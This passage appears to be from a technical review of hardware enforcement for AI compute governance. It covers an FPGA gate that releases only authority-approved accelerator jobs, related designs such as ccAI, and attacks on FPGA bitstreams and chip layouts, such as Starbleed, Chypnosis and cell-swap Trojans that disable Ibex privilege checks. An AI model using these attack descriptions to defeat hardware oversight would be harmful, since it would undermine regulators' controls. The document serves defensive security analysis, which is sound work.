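El-Hadedy tested the gate on a PYNQ-Z2 development board running SmolLM2, a language model with 30 layers. Each layer needs seven matrix multiplications, so one pass through the model takes 210 jobs. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs in 100 passes.

The attacks altered the tag, one of the three addresses, the matrix sizes or the control settings, or repeated a job that had already run. El-Hadedy tried each of these seven kinds of attack ten times at each of the 210 positions, and the gate rejected all 14,700 attempts. After every rejection, the gate released a fresh approved job without a restart, so a stream of bad jobs could not jam it. El-Hadedy made another 5,880 attempts while a training program was updating the model's weights. The stored weights, counters and logs did not change during any rejection.

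These results depend on the gate's own report. The processor cannot read the accelerator's registers, so El-Hadedy counted a job as rejected when the gate's status register showed a rejection. A faulty gate that wrote to the accelerator and then reported a rejection could have passed most of the tests. For approved jobs, El-Hadedy also compared the accelerator's output with a software calculation, and the two matched in all 1,980 cases compared.

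The hardware tests did not include the mixing attack. In the tested system, the authority builds every job itself from addresses registered at set-up. All the jobs on a board therefore have the same three addresses, and a mixture could differ from an approved job only in its sizes. El-Hadedy also did not test shortened or reordered jobs, bus errors or writes to a busy gate on the hardware, and relied on the proof for those cases.

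### What the proof covers

El-Hadedy used the open-source tools SymbiYosys and Z3 to prove the 33 properties by induction, along with 72 supporting checks on the contents of the buffers. One property is that the gate starts writing to the accelerator only after the cipher reports a valid tag and the sequence number passes its check. Others are that nothing can change the quarantined job between approval and release, and that nobody can change the key once it is locked. The proof covers all inputs from the processor, any register addresses, and any job of up to 32 writes. A designer could therefore put the gate in front of a different accelerator without a new proof, as long as that accelerator's jobs are lists of register writes that end with a start bit.

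El-Hadedy used the tool to confirm that the gate can reach all six of its possible outcomes, including a successful release. This rules out a gate that satisfies the properties by never releasing anything. In a second check, the proof correctly failed for each of 12 faults that El-Hadedy put into the Verilog one at a time, such as a missing comparison of sequence numbers or an update of last_seq after the release instead of before it.

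The proof's largest omission is the cipher, which it treats as a black box that may output anything. This is one reason the proof takes seconds and not hours. A cipher circuit that marked every tag valid would therefore satisfy all 33 properties, and the gate would then release any forged job with a high enough sequence number. The evidence against such a fault comes from testing. The circuit accepts jobs sealed by a software version of the cipher that reproduces NIST's published examples, and it rejected all 12,600 altered jobs.

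The proof covers the Verilog but not the netlist, and assumes that a reset happens only once, at the start. It also doesn't cover the authority, which runs on a second board, holds the key and decides which jobs to approve. WADJET needs no trusted software to check jobs on the accelerator's board, but if a bug made the authority approve a job that breaks the rule, the approval would be valid and the gate would release the job. In FlexHEG, the guarantee processor would be the natural place to run the authority, so that processor's firmware would still need verification.

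Outsiders cannot yet rebuild the gate or repeat the proof on their own. A regulator would need both the hardware design files and the formal properties. El-Hadedy has not published the design files, because they belong to a sponsored project, but offers the properties on request.

### What the gate costs

The gate uses only 3,965 lookup tables, or 7.45% of those on the FPGA, but that is about three quarters as many as the accelerator it protects uses. The accelerator uses all of the FPGA's larger memory blocks, while the gate needs none.

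Starting a sealed job takes about 13 µs, compared with about 3 µs for writing the registers directly. Copying the sealed job into the gate takes most of that time, and the gate itself needs less than 4 µs. The extra 10 µs does not depend on the size of the matrices, because the gate handles only the 12 writes. Jobs typically ran for 0.72 or 2.09 ms, depending on their type, so the gate added between 0.5% and 1.4% to their run time.

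These times start once the sealed job is in the processor's memory. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authority takes to seal a job and send it over the network, which could easily be longer than everything else. The authority could hide this delay by sending approvals in advance, but it would then have to decide earlier.

### Access control and encrypted channels

Other FPGA designs check units smaller than a job. The kind that uses the least hardware restricts which addresses each component may use. *AKER* (Restuccia, Meza and Kastner, 2021) puts a wrapper around every untrusted component on a chip. The wrapper holds separate lists of the address ranges the component may read and write. It compares each request with all the ranges at once, which adds one clock cycle. After a forbidden request, it cuts the component off and alerts a root of trust (OpenTitan in this paper). A wrapper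 takes 263 lookup tables for two ranges and 730 for 16.

Blocking forbidden memory requests at their source keeps them from delaying other components. In one experiment, a component flooded the chip with them. When the check was at the memory, a short access by another component took 38.72 µs instead of the usual 1.22 µs. With AKER's wrappers checking at the source, the access still took 1.22 µs, because the forbidden requests never entered the shared connections.

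AKER would not stop the operator in the two-job example, because the operator's software is allowed to write all 12 registers. It could limit the damage, however, if a wrapper around the accelerator restricted the accelerator to certain regions of memory. El-Hadedy cites AKER as a precedent for formal verification, but Restuccia and colleagues checked its properties, 316 of them for the wrapper alone, by simulation with Radix and did not prove them.

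Encrypted channels offer more protection but add more overhead. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) describes one for customers who rent FPGAs in the cloud. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the physical machine, all the software on the host and the cloud provider's own logic on the FPGA. This is closer to a regulator's problem than WADJET's assumptions are, though they still trust the FPGA's manufacturer and packaging. A component called the Shield surrounds the customer's accelerator, decrypts and authenticates each register message, and can encrypt everything the accelerator stores in external memory.

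A Shield that protects only registers takes 12,423 lookup tables, by El-Hadedy's count, and hardly slows the accelerator. Protecting memory makes programs take 1.20 to 3.83 times as long. One layer of a neural network, which reads its data in large blocks, took at most 1.35 times as long.

*Salus* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) links the FPGA to a trusted execution environment on the host's processor. Each register message carries a session counter, so an attacker cannot replay an old one. The protective logic uses 27,667 lookup tables. Zou and colleagues report comparisons for three accelerators, which took at most 5% longer to run. Bulk data goes through a second channel without this protection, so the accelerator's developer has to add encryption for it.

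ShEF and Salus both forward each register message as soon as they have checked it, so part of a job can reach the accelerator before a later part fails its check. El-Hadedy found no counter for register messages in the description of ShEF, which would make it open to the mixing attack. Whether Salus is open to the attack depends on whether its counter values must be consecutive, which the Salus paper does not specify. El-Hadedy modelled these rules from the published descriptions and did not attack either system.

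The greater difficulty for a regulator is that ShEF and Salus protect a customer from the company that runs the machines, but let whoever holds the customer's key send any job. The same circuits could enforce a rule if the regulator held the key, but the regulator would then need something like WADJET's authority to decide which messages to send.

Some earlier designs check whole tasks before they start. According to El-Hadedy's survey, CAGE and StrongBox use a privileged software monitor on an Arm processor to do this, which increases running times by about 5% to 16%. Graviton checks tasks inside the GPU, which requires changes to the GPU that its developers only emulated. WADJET's contribution is to make this check in fixed logic in front of an unmodified accelerator.

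### A filter in front of a data-centre accelerator

Data-centre accelerators are usually finished products that outsiders cannot modify. Many connect to the host through PCI Express, a standard link that carries data and commands in packets. *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts a security controller on this link, between the host and the accelerator. All packets on the link share a basic format, so one design works for many products. The team ran the controller with three Nvidia GPUs, including the A100, and with accelerators from Tenstorrent and Enflame, without changing their drivers or applications.

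Each packet has a header with its type, sender, receiver and address. The controller compares the header with two tables of rules. The first table blocks packets from unauthorized senders, and the second selects one of three treatments for the rest:

- Packets with secret contents, such as model weights and results, travel encrypted on the host's side of the controller, which also checks that nobody has altered them.
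- For commands and other contents that are not secret, the controller checks for alterations and can also check particular values, such as the register that locates the accelerator's page table.
- Harmless packets, such as interrupts, pass straight through.

After a task, the controller can restart the accelerator to clear its memory. A sealed case with pressure and temperature sensors protects the controller, the accelerator and the connection between them. The controller includes the sensors' status in its attestation.

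With the language model Llama-2 7B on an A100, the controller increased total response time by 0.05% to 5.67%. The time to the first token (a piece of a word) rose by up to 6.1%. A version without the team's optimizations, which mostly reduce the messages between host and controller, took roughly eight to ten times as long. For larger models, with up to 83 billion parameters, the controller increased the time by at most 4.8%, though the team compressed the weights of the largest ones to fit them on one GPU.

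The prototype runs on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA and uses 218,600 adaptive lookup tables. Intel's tables differ from those in the other designs, but this is about four times as many as El-Hadedy's entire FPGA contains. Most of them, 175,500, are used to encrypt a fast stream of packets and check their integrity, while the filter that decides which packets may pass uses only 11,300.

The table compares the five designs. The last two columns give each project's own measurements on different devices and workloads, so they are useful for comparing orders of magnitude but not for ranking the designs.

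| Design | What it checks at a time | Holds a whole job until checked | Rejects repeats | Lookup tables | Reported cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKER | One memory or register access | No | No | 263–730 per wrapper | One clock cycle per access |
| ShEF | One register message or block of memory | No | For memory, where configured | 12,423 (registers only) | Almost none for registers; 1.20–3.83 times the running time with memory |
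| Salus | One register message | No | Yes, for messages | 27,667 | 1.00–1.05 times the running time |
| ccAI | One PCI Express packet | No | Yes, for packets | 218,600 (Intel type) | 0.05–5.67% for a full response |
| WADJET | One job of 12 writes | Yes | Yes, for jobs | 3,965 | About 10 µs per job |

ccAI has the right position for a regulator's gate, since everything the host sends to the accelerator over this link has to pass through it. But it trusts the wrong party. Its purpose is to protect a customer's work from the cloud company, so it trusts the virtual machine in which the customer's application and the accelerator's driver run. Software in that virtual machine can submit any job and, with the right keys, change the filter's rules. If the company under regulation controlled the virtual machine, ccAI would protect the company's secrets without restricting its work.

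A regulator could keep the hardware and change who holds the keys. The controller would still need a way to recognize a job, because its rules apply to single packets. A GPU job is also harder to capture than 12 register writes. The driver typically puts long lists of commands in memory and then tells the GPU where to find them. A gate would have to check those lists and then prevent the processor from changing them before the GPU reads them. WADJET avoids this problem because the whole job fits in its quarantine buffer.

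### From one board to a cluster

WADJET's accelerator takes around a millisecond for a typical job, so it would need roughly a thousand approvals per second to stay busy. A data-centre GPU is far faster. If an accelerator ran the 0.72 ms job a hundred times faster, it would finish in 7.2 µs, and an extra 10 µs at the start would more than double the total. A faster gate would reduce the delay, and the accelerator could work on one job while the gate checked the next. The authority could also approve larger units, such as a complete pass through a model, but this would require a larger buffer or a different job format because the current gate holds at most 32 writes. If several programs shared the accelerator, the gate would also need a sequence register for each stream.

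The number of devices is another obstacle. Each ccAI controller serves one accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 100,000 controllers, each with a large FPGA and a sealed case. Wang, Tang and colleagues expect that a later version could serve several accelerators. They announced in their conference slides that a ccAI product had been released, which suggests that someone considers the hardware practical for ordinary cloud servers.

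Large training clusters also fail to meet the first of El-Hadedy's conditions. Their GPUs exchange data directly over dedicated links, so data can reach a GPU without passing through a gate on the host's PCI Express connection. ccAI does not yet support GPUs with other connectors, such as Nvidia's SXM modules. Wang, Tang and colleagues think they could adapt it if the link carried identifiable units like packets and had an open format, which depends on the manufacturer.

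The manufacturer could remove several of these obstacles by building the gate into the accelerator, where it could monitor every link. Nvidia has built confidential computing into its GPUs since the H100. But a built-in gate would lose the main advantage of an external FPGA, which is that outsiders could inspect it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, found that the lack of public detail makes it hard to judge whether the system meets its security requirements or could withstand attack.

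## Whether the FPGA itself can be trusted

Anyone who can load a bitstream onto an FPGA can also replace the one already there. If the operator controls the configuration of an FPGA that holds a gate like WADJET, they can replace the gate with plain wires that pass every job to the accelerator. The proof about the gate would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the circuit on the chip. A regulator who chooses an FPGA because its logic is easy to inspect and update therefore has to control what gets loaded and trust the manufacturer's circuits and firmware that load it.

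### Controls the operator must not have

On the Zynq-7000, the family of chips that El-Hadedy used, software on the processor can reconfigure the FPGA logic, reset it and change its clock. WADJET's guarantees hold only if the operator cannot use any of these controls, load the key or see it being loaded. An operator who could reset the gate and load its own key could approve its own jobs. An operator who saw the key during loading could forge approvals without a reset. The proof also assumes that every signal arrives before the next clock tick. A faster clock could violate that assumption and make registers store wrong values.

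The timing margin can be small. At 125 MHz a clock cycle lasts 8 ns, and the slowest path in El-Hadedy's design has 0.048 ns of slack. If the clock ran more than about 0.6% faster, the circuit would fail the design tools' timing checks. That path is in the accelerator, so the gate itself may tolerate a faster clock.

El-Hadedy would put these controls in the processor's "secure world", a protected mode that ordinary software cannot enter. In the prototype, a set-up program on the board loads the configuration and the key, and El-Hadedy assumes that program can be trusted. The secure world also depends on firmware, which can have bugs. AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025) reports that firmware on a newer Zynq family did not check whether requests came from the secure world, so ordinary software could potentially read secure memory and switch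 parts of the chip on and off. AMD fixed this in November 2025.

AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* describes a similar flaw in another device family's loader. The loader can reload device images and read back the FPGA's configuration on request, but it did not check whether the requesting processor was allowed to use the memory named in the request.

A gate on a separate FPGA, as in ccAI, does not share a chip with the operator's software. But the FPGA still has a configuration port and usually loads its bitstream from a separate memory chip, so the protective enclosure has to cover both.

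### From proved Verilog to a netlist

Even with the right source code and an honest operator, a design tool could produce the wrong circuit. The key lock from the earlier example shows how. The next value of its lock bit L depends only on the reset signal r, the set signal s and L itself, so it fits in one six-input lookup table. Each of the 128 key bits depends on five inputs (r, the write signal w, L, the old bit and the new bit), so it also fits in one table. A straightforward synthesis tool would use 129 lookup tables in total.

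Suppose a bug in the tool puts a 0 instead of a 1 in the entry for r = 0, L = 1 and s = 0. The lock then opens by itself on the first tick when s is 0. Such bugs can be hard to recognize. Engineers often blame their own designs for synthesis errors, according to *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025).

Equivalence checking can catch this bug. The checker pairs each register in the Verilog with one in the netlist. Let F(x, i) be the next state of the Verilog design for state x and inputs i, and let G(x, i) be the next state of the netlist. The checker tries to prove that

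F(x, i) = G(x, i) for all x and i.

If the check succeeds and both circuits start in the same state, then by induction they always stay in the same state. The checker also compares their outputs. For one key bit there are only 32 combinations of inputs, and for the lock bit there are eight, one of which exposes the bug. Lau and colleagues point out that comparing one clock cycle at a time makes an explosion in the number of states less likely. The check is harder if the synthesis tool has moved logic across registers, because the registers no longer match one to one.

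An equivalence checker replaces trust in the synthesis tool with trust in the checker. Wickerson (2025), in *Towards more reliable EDA tools*, comments that "All these tools are too buggy" about a chain of design tools that includes an equivalence checker. Lööw (2021), in *Lutsig*, notes that the tools used for the original proof and for synthesis may also interpret Verilog differently. For example, Verilog has a value X for an unknown bit. The simulation rules define how each operation handles X, while synthesis tools commonly treat it as a free choice between 0 and 1, so two correct tools could give the same design different meanings.

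Lööw's compiler, Lutsig, deals with both problems by working inside HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It translates Verilog into a netlist of lookup tables, arithmetic cells and registers for one class of FPGAs. Lööw proved most of the translation correct in advance. Lutsig handles the last step, which fits the logic into lookup tables, by checking each result against its input. A property proved about the source then carries over to the netlist, and the reader does not have to trust anyone's interpretation of Verilog.

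Lutsig accepts only a small part of Verilog. It supports addition, equality comparison and basic logic, but not multiplication. Most existing processor cores would need rewriting before Lutsig could compile them. The proof also does not cover the steps after the netlist.

Vericert covers an earlier step, translating C to Verilog. That step matters for designs like El-Hadedy's accelerator, which was generated by an unverified C-to-Verilog tool. *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis* (Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues, 2021) proves that Vericert preserves the behaviour of the C program. The hardware it produced was about ten times slower than hardware from an unverified optimizing tool, or about twice as slow for programs without division. Herklotz and Wickerson later made the hardware 2.1 times faster by improving how Vericert schedules operations (*Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified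 High-Level Synthesis*, 2024). An engineer still needs another tool to turn the Verilog into a netlist.

Solver-based methods can handle larger commercial devices. The Lakeroad tool, from *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024), searches for a way to implement a design using an FPGA's components, then checks that the implementation matches the design for a set number of clock cycles. It supports devices from Xilinx (now part of AMD), Lattice and Intel, as well as SOFA, an open-source FPGA. Its result depends on how accurately it models the FPGA's components.

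### From a netlist to a bitstream

A place-and-route tool next assigns each function to a physical lookup table and selects the switches that connect the tables. Another program encodes these choices as a bitstream. An error in either step could make the circuit differ from the design that was proved correct, just as a synthesis error could.

Open tools can take a design all the way to a bitstream for some commercial FPGAs. *Yosys+nextpnr* (2019) describes a system in which Yosys performs synthesis and nextpnr performs placement and routing. For example, Yosys can implement an eight-input function, which has 256 possible input combinations, using four 64-bit lookup tables and three selectors to choose between them. Lau's team used these tools to target the Lattice ECP5, a low-cost FPGA, for its verified processor.

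Neither tool comes with a proof of correctness. Their advantage is that auditors can read their source code and build the same bitstream independently. If several organizations get identical files from the same source and tool versions, nobody has secretly altered just one organization's build, though all the files could still contain the same bug.

An auditor could avoid trusting these steps by converting the finished bitstream back into a netlist and comparing it with the proved design. But manufacturers usually keep secret which bit controls which component. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two decades of reverse-engineering research and found no public, peer-reviewed academic tool that can recover arbitrary netlists from bitstreams. Two open-source projects, Project X-Ray and IceStorm, are the only usable alternatives, and neither is complete.

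Some papers in the survey claim 100% accuracy, but one bases this on a three-bit adder. Progress on newer devices is difficult. AMD's older design software, discontinued in 2013, often let researchers change one component at a time and see which bits changed, but AMD's current software doesn't allow such fine control. Researchers have studied Intel's FPGAs much less, and manufacturers try to prohibit this kind of analysis in their licences.

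For a large commercial FPGA, an auditor today would have to trust at least the items in the last column of this table.

| Step | Available check | What the auditor still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Verilog to netlist | Equivalence checking, or Lutsig for a small part of Verilog | The checker and its interpretation of Verilog |
| Placement and routing | Equivalence checking on the routed netlist | The manufacturer's estimates of signal delays |
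| Netlist to bitstream | Partial conversion back to a netlist on some devices | The manufacturer's encoding software |
| Loading | A signature check by the FPGA | The configuration circuits, the boot firmware and the holder of the signing key |
| Operation | Tests on the finished device | The FPGA's silicon |

### Loading the right bitstream

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when they lose power, so they load the bitstream again at every start, usually from a separate memory chip. *BOLT* (2025) describes the usual protection, in which the FPGA checks the bitstream's signature with a built-in public key, decrypts the bitstream with a built-in secret key and then configures its logic. As with secure boot, this helps the regulator only if the operator does not have the signing key.

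A regulator would publish the configuration, so it needs the signature check more than secrecy. Most commercial customers have the opposite priority because they want to stop competitors from copying their designs. For governance, attacks that only reveal a bitstream matter less than attacks that let someone load a different one.

Starbleed, an attack published in 2020, broke both the secrecy and the authenticity of bitstreams on Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 devices, as *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) recounts. The flaw is in the silicon, so only replacing the chip removes it, according to the Horst Görtz Institute, where the discoverers worked. Other researchers later used a flaw in boot software to carry out Starbleed on the Zynq-7000, the family that WADJET uses.

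Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ devices resisted Starbleed but had a different vulnerability, JustSTART. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) says attackers could load any bitstream onto devices that checked signatures but did not enforce encryption. AMD told customers to set a permanent fuse that makes encryption compulsory. The configuration can still be public, because AMD says customers who don't need secrecy can handle the encryption key as they like.

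Several results from 2025 and 2026 concern reading data out of the chip:

- The Chypnosis attack extracts the contents of registers and memory. AMD believes its Artix-7 and Kintex-7 devices are affected, and AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* lists a dozen other product lines still under investigation as of December 2025.
- Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026), in *Leakback CRC*, recovered the full netlist of an encrypted design on a 7-Series device by optical probing. They exploited a feature that checks the configuration for accidental errors.
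- AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) reports a related attack on bitstreams that change part of a running FPGA.

Chypnosis is the most serious of these attacks for a gate because it could reveal the gate's key, whereas the optical attacks would mostly reveal a design that the regulator had already published. AMD notes that well-designed applications keep keys in registers only for a limited time, but WADJET has to keep its key for the whole session because it needs the key for every job. Ruhr University Bochum (2025) reports that the attack also defeated the alert handler, which normally responds to such threats, in versions of OpenTitan running on FPGAs. AMD suggests adding a clock monitor and a reset that does not depend on the clock. The discoverers tested this defence successfully, but AMD has not confirmed that it works.

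In response to the optical attack, AMD advises assuming that its bitstream protection does not cover an attacker who physically possesses the device. It recommends tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures where the risk is higher. In AI governance, the operator normally possesses the device, so much of the security would depend on the enclosure.

Attackers can also exploit partial reconfiguration, which replaces some of the FPGA's logic while the rest keeps running. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attack on FPGAs shared between users that redirects part of a bitstream to a different address. A gate does not need to share its FPGA with untrusted designs, so a regulator could forbid both sharing and partial reconfiguration.

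Cloud companies that accept bitstreams from many customers need to screen them for malicious circuits. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a detector that looks for statistical patterns in the bytes, and proposes moving its slowest part into hardware to cut the delay from seconds to milliseconds. A regulator with one approved bitstream has an easier task, because it can compare the file's hash with the published one and reject any file that doesn't match, even if the change is harmless. The comparison still has to happen somewhere the operator cannot interfere.

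### A Trojan without a known target

The best security argument for FPGAs is that they could help defend against Trojans added at the factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that FPGAs could run some or all of a guarantee processor's logic. Auditors could examine the configuration publicly, and the chip's uniform structure might make physical irregularities easier to find. An inspector can compare thousands of nearly identical blocks, which a processor's control logic doesn't have. Petrie and Aarne also propose using different configurations with equivalent logic, which would make many Trojans impractical.

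Varying the configuration between devices could limit the effect of tampering at the factory. Suppose a factory secretly alters one lookup table in every Zynq-7020, which has 53,200 of them. If the regulator later places the key lock's 129 tables at random, the chance that the altered table is among them is 129/53,200, or about 0.24%. With independent random placements on 1,000 devices, the alteration would affect about two or three locks. If every device used a placement that the factory had known in advance, the factory could have compromised all 1,000.

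Real placements are less random than this because related logic has to be close together to meet timing limits. Each variant also needs its own timing check, equivalence check and signature. An attacker may need only one compromised device to steal a model, whereas an operator who wants to escape a limit on total computation needs many compromised gates.

Varying the placement does not help against a Trojan in the configuration circuits, the clock network or the pins, because these do not move. A loader that secretly accepted a second signing key would let an attacker replace every variant. Petrie and Aarne cite a 2014 analysis of Trojans in FPGAs for the argument about variants, but give no figures for how much variants would reduce the risk.

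The Betrusted project's handheld device, Precursor, runs a RISC-V processor on an FPGA so that owners can build the processor from source code themselves. Precursor's main FPGA is from the 7-Series, so it has the weakness that Starbleed exposed.

Another defence is to use chips from several manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne describe three guarantee processors that run the same instructions and use the majority result when their outputs differ. FPGAs could make this cheaper, because engineers can compile much of the same Verilog for chips from different companies. The circuit that selects the majority result would still need to be trustworthy.

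### Comparison with a fixed chip

A fixed chip has no bitstream to replace, and its logic is faster than an FPGA's, where signals pass through programmable switches and general-purpose tables that add delay. Petrie and Aarne consider network cards a promising place to monitor AI workloads, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card handles up to 800 gigabits per second. To keep up, a circuit would have to process 6,400 bits per tick at WADJET's clock speed of 125 MHz, but only 800 at 1 GHz. A circuit that processes more bits per tick takes up more of the chip and leaves more logic to check, though larger FPGAs can run faster than El-Hadedy's.

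A fixed chip can also be more open to inspection than a commercial FPGA. Hickey traced all 288 flip-flops that came from Lean-checked descriptions into a chip's final layout and found no mismatches, but had not yet repeated this check for the revised design that was shipped. On a commercial FPGA, an outsider can trace a design only as far as the bitstream format is known, and can't read the layout of the chip underneath.

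An auditor cannot easily confirm that the silicon in either kind of chip matches its design. Karadağ and colleagues found that public research on how to image chips mostly covers features of 28 nm and larger. Xilinx made its 7-Series at 28 nm and UltraScale+ at 16 nm. Outsiders are therefore better equipped to inspect the 7-Series, whose bitstream protection the Starbleed attack broke.

| Question | Fixed chip | FPGA |
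|---|---|---|
| What can outsiders read? | The RTL and layout, if the designer publishes them | The RTL and bitstream, but usually not the chip's own design |
| How can the owner fix an error in the logic? | By replacing the chip | By loading a new bitstream |
| How can the owner fix an error in the loading circuits? | By replacing the chip | By replacing the chip, unless a setting or firmware update avoids the error |
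| How could an operator replace the logic? | By altering or swapping the chip | By the same means, or by loading another bitstream |

The ability to update is valuable because the rules and the known attacks will change. Under the FlexHEG design, each update would require approval from enough of the parties that agreed to the system. A signature check alone is not enough, because old versions keep their valid signatures. If version 2 of a gate fixes a bug in version 1, the operator could load version 1 again. The device therefore also needs rollback protection, such as a stored version number that can only increase and that the operator cannot reset.

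A fixed processor with updatable firmware is a compromise, because its owner can change the rules without changing the circuits. An operator who loaded false firmware could also change the rules, but could not remove a key lock or memory protection built into the silicon. With an FPGA, the regulator can repair those circuits too, but an attacker who defeats the loader can also control them.

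## Experiments on manufactured chips: hidden changes, physical attacks and inspection

A proof about RTL does not show that the factory built the circuit the RTL describes, or that the chip will resist an attacker with physical access. One team showed that swapping two cells in the layout of an Ibex core would switch off its privilege checks without changing how the core looks in the microscope images inspectors use. Another team extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. Inspectors can find many changes by imaging a chip, but the usual method destroys the chip and can take more than a day per square millimetre.

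### What the model leaves out

The proof about the key lock assumes that its bits change only according to the two rules. A dishonest factory could build a different circuit, and even an honest factory's circuit would also respond to light, supply voltage, temperature and clock speed, none of which appear in the RTL.

Most companies that design chips send their layout files to another company's factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single employee with access to those files, or an intruder in the system that receives them, could insert a Trojan by replacing a few gates. The factory would then make the altered chip by its normal process, so its managers need not be involved.

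### Trojans in the dopants

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, designed Trojans that change only a chip's dopants, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts. An inverter, the gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has one transistor that connects its output to the supply voltage and another that connects it to ground. By changing the dopants, Becker's team made the first connection permanent and disabled the second, so the inverter always outputs 1. An inspector who compared the metal layers and transistor outlines with the layout would see no difference.

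The team applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator fills two 128-bit registers, k and c, with random bits, then encrypts c with k as the key and outputs the result. The Trojan fixes all of k and 96 bits of c at values the attacker knows, which leaves only 32 random bits. The output still passes NIST's statistical tests for randomness, because encryption makes even predictable inputs look random. But there are only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible outputs, and an attacker could try them all in 72 minutes at a million per second.

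If a guarantee processor used this generator to make its attestation key, the attacker could work out the key and forge the processor's statements.

Becker's team also altered two gates in a circuit for the AES cipher that was designed to resist power measurements. For one combination of inputs, an altered gate used 121 femtojoules of energy instead of 68. The circuit's logic did not change, so a functional proof would still hold for the manufactured chip. But the extra power use created a hidden side channel that revealed the secret key to the attacker.

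As of 2013, the only known hardware Trojans came from academic research. Becker and colleagues thought the main practical obstacle for an attacker was probably having to reverse-engineer the design and learn how the factory would test it. An open design removes much of this obstacle because its RTL, and often its tests, are public. Publishing a RISC-V core therefore helps auditors check it, but also helps an attacker at the factory find the right gate to change.

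Some electron microscopes can show differences in dopants, but Dorschel's team expects such images to be expensive and hard to obtain with consistent quality across a whole chip.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Chip designers build most digital logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made layouts that each perform one function, such as inverting a signal. The factory supplies a library of these cells. Design tools place them in rows and fill the gaps with filler cells, which perform no logic function. An attacker can therefore insert a Trojan by replacing a filler cell with a logic cell, or one logic cell with another.

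*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether inspectors could find such changes in four chips from successive manufacturing generations, nominally 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions, adding four logic cells and replacing six. The blue team didn't know where the changes were. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design file.

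| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | Unchanged cells flagged | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 cells, few enough to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The software took two to five hours per chip.

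Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the chips already existed, so the red team altered the design files instead of putting Trojans in the chips. This makes little difference to software that looks for mismatches. A more serious limitation is that the changes were chosen at random, whereas a real attacker would choose a replacement that is hard to see. The success rate of 37 in 40 therefore doesn't predict how often inspectors would catch a deliberate attack.

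The imaged area of the 28 nm chip was 0.96 mm². At the same speed, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to image an 800 mm² chip, roughly the size of a large AI accelerator. The newest accelerators also have much smaller features. A guarantee processor with a small core could take up only a few square millimetres, so microscopy is far more practical for the processor that enforces a rule than for the accelerator it monitors.

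### Cells that look alike

The Bochum researchers hoped that better microscopes and machine learning would catch the three changes they had missed at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues used the Bochum team's published images to find out whether poor images or the cells themselves had caused the misses.

In an image taken from the back, the most reliable features of a cell are its vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Dorschel's team combined 50 images of each type of cell and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the effects of dust and noise. They then compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that line up, so a score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

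| Generation | Average similarity | Highest similarity | Pairs with identical patterns | Cells of those types on the test chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1 | 8,298 (1.8%) |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1 | 31 (0.003%) |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 | 9,631 (0.7%) |

In nearly all the identical pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other. For example, the XOR and XNOR cells in the 28 nm library have identical via patterns. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are equal. Several inverters and buffers in the library also have identical via patterns (a buffer passes its input on unchanged).

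The same method found the original changes better than the earlier software did, detecting all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. Dorschel's team reports fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its figures show a reduction on only two. False alarms rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Better analysis can find many replacements, but no analysis of via patterns can distinguish two cells with the same pattern.

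The team made complete layouts of the Ibex core, including its physical memory protection, to see what an attacker could do with such cells. Replacing two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the core treat all code as having the highest privilege level. Any program could then read secret keys in protected memory. The replacements fit the existing wiring, so the attacker would not have to change it.

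Neither the proofs about Ibex nor an equivalence check on its netlist would help, because both come before the attacker changes the layout.

Dorschel's team simulated these chips but did not manufacture them. A test program that tried to read forbidden memory would expose this Trojan immediately. A Trojan that stayed inactive until it received a secret trigger would escape such a test, but it would require replacing many more cells, giving inspectors more chances to find it. The 65 nm version is not perfectly hidden, because no two cells in that library have identical patterns.

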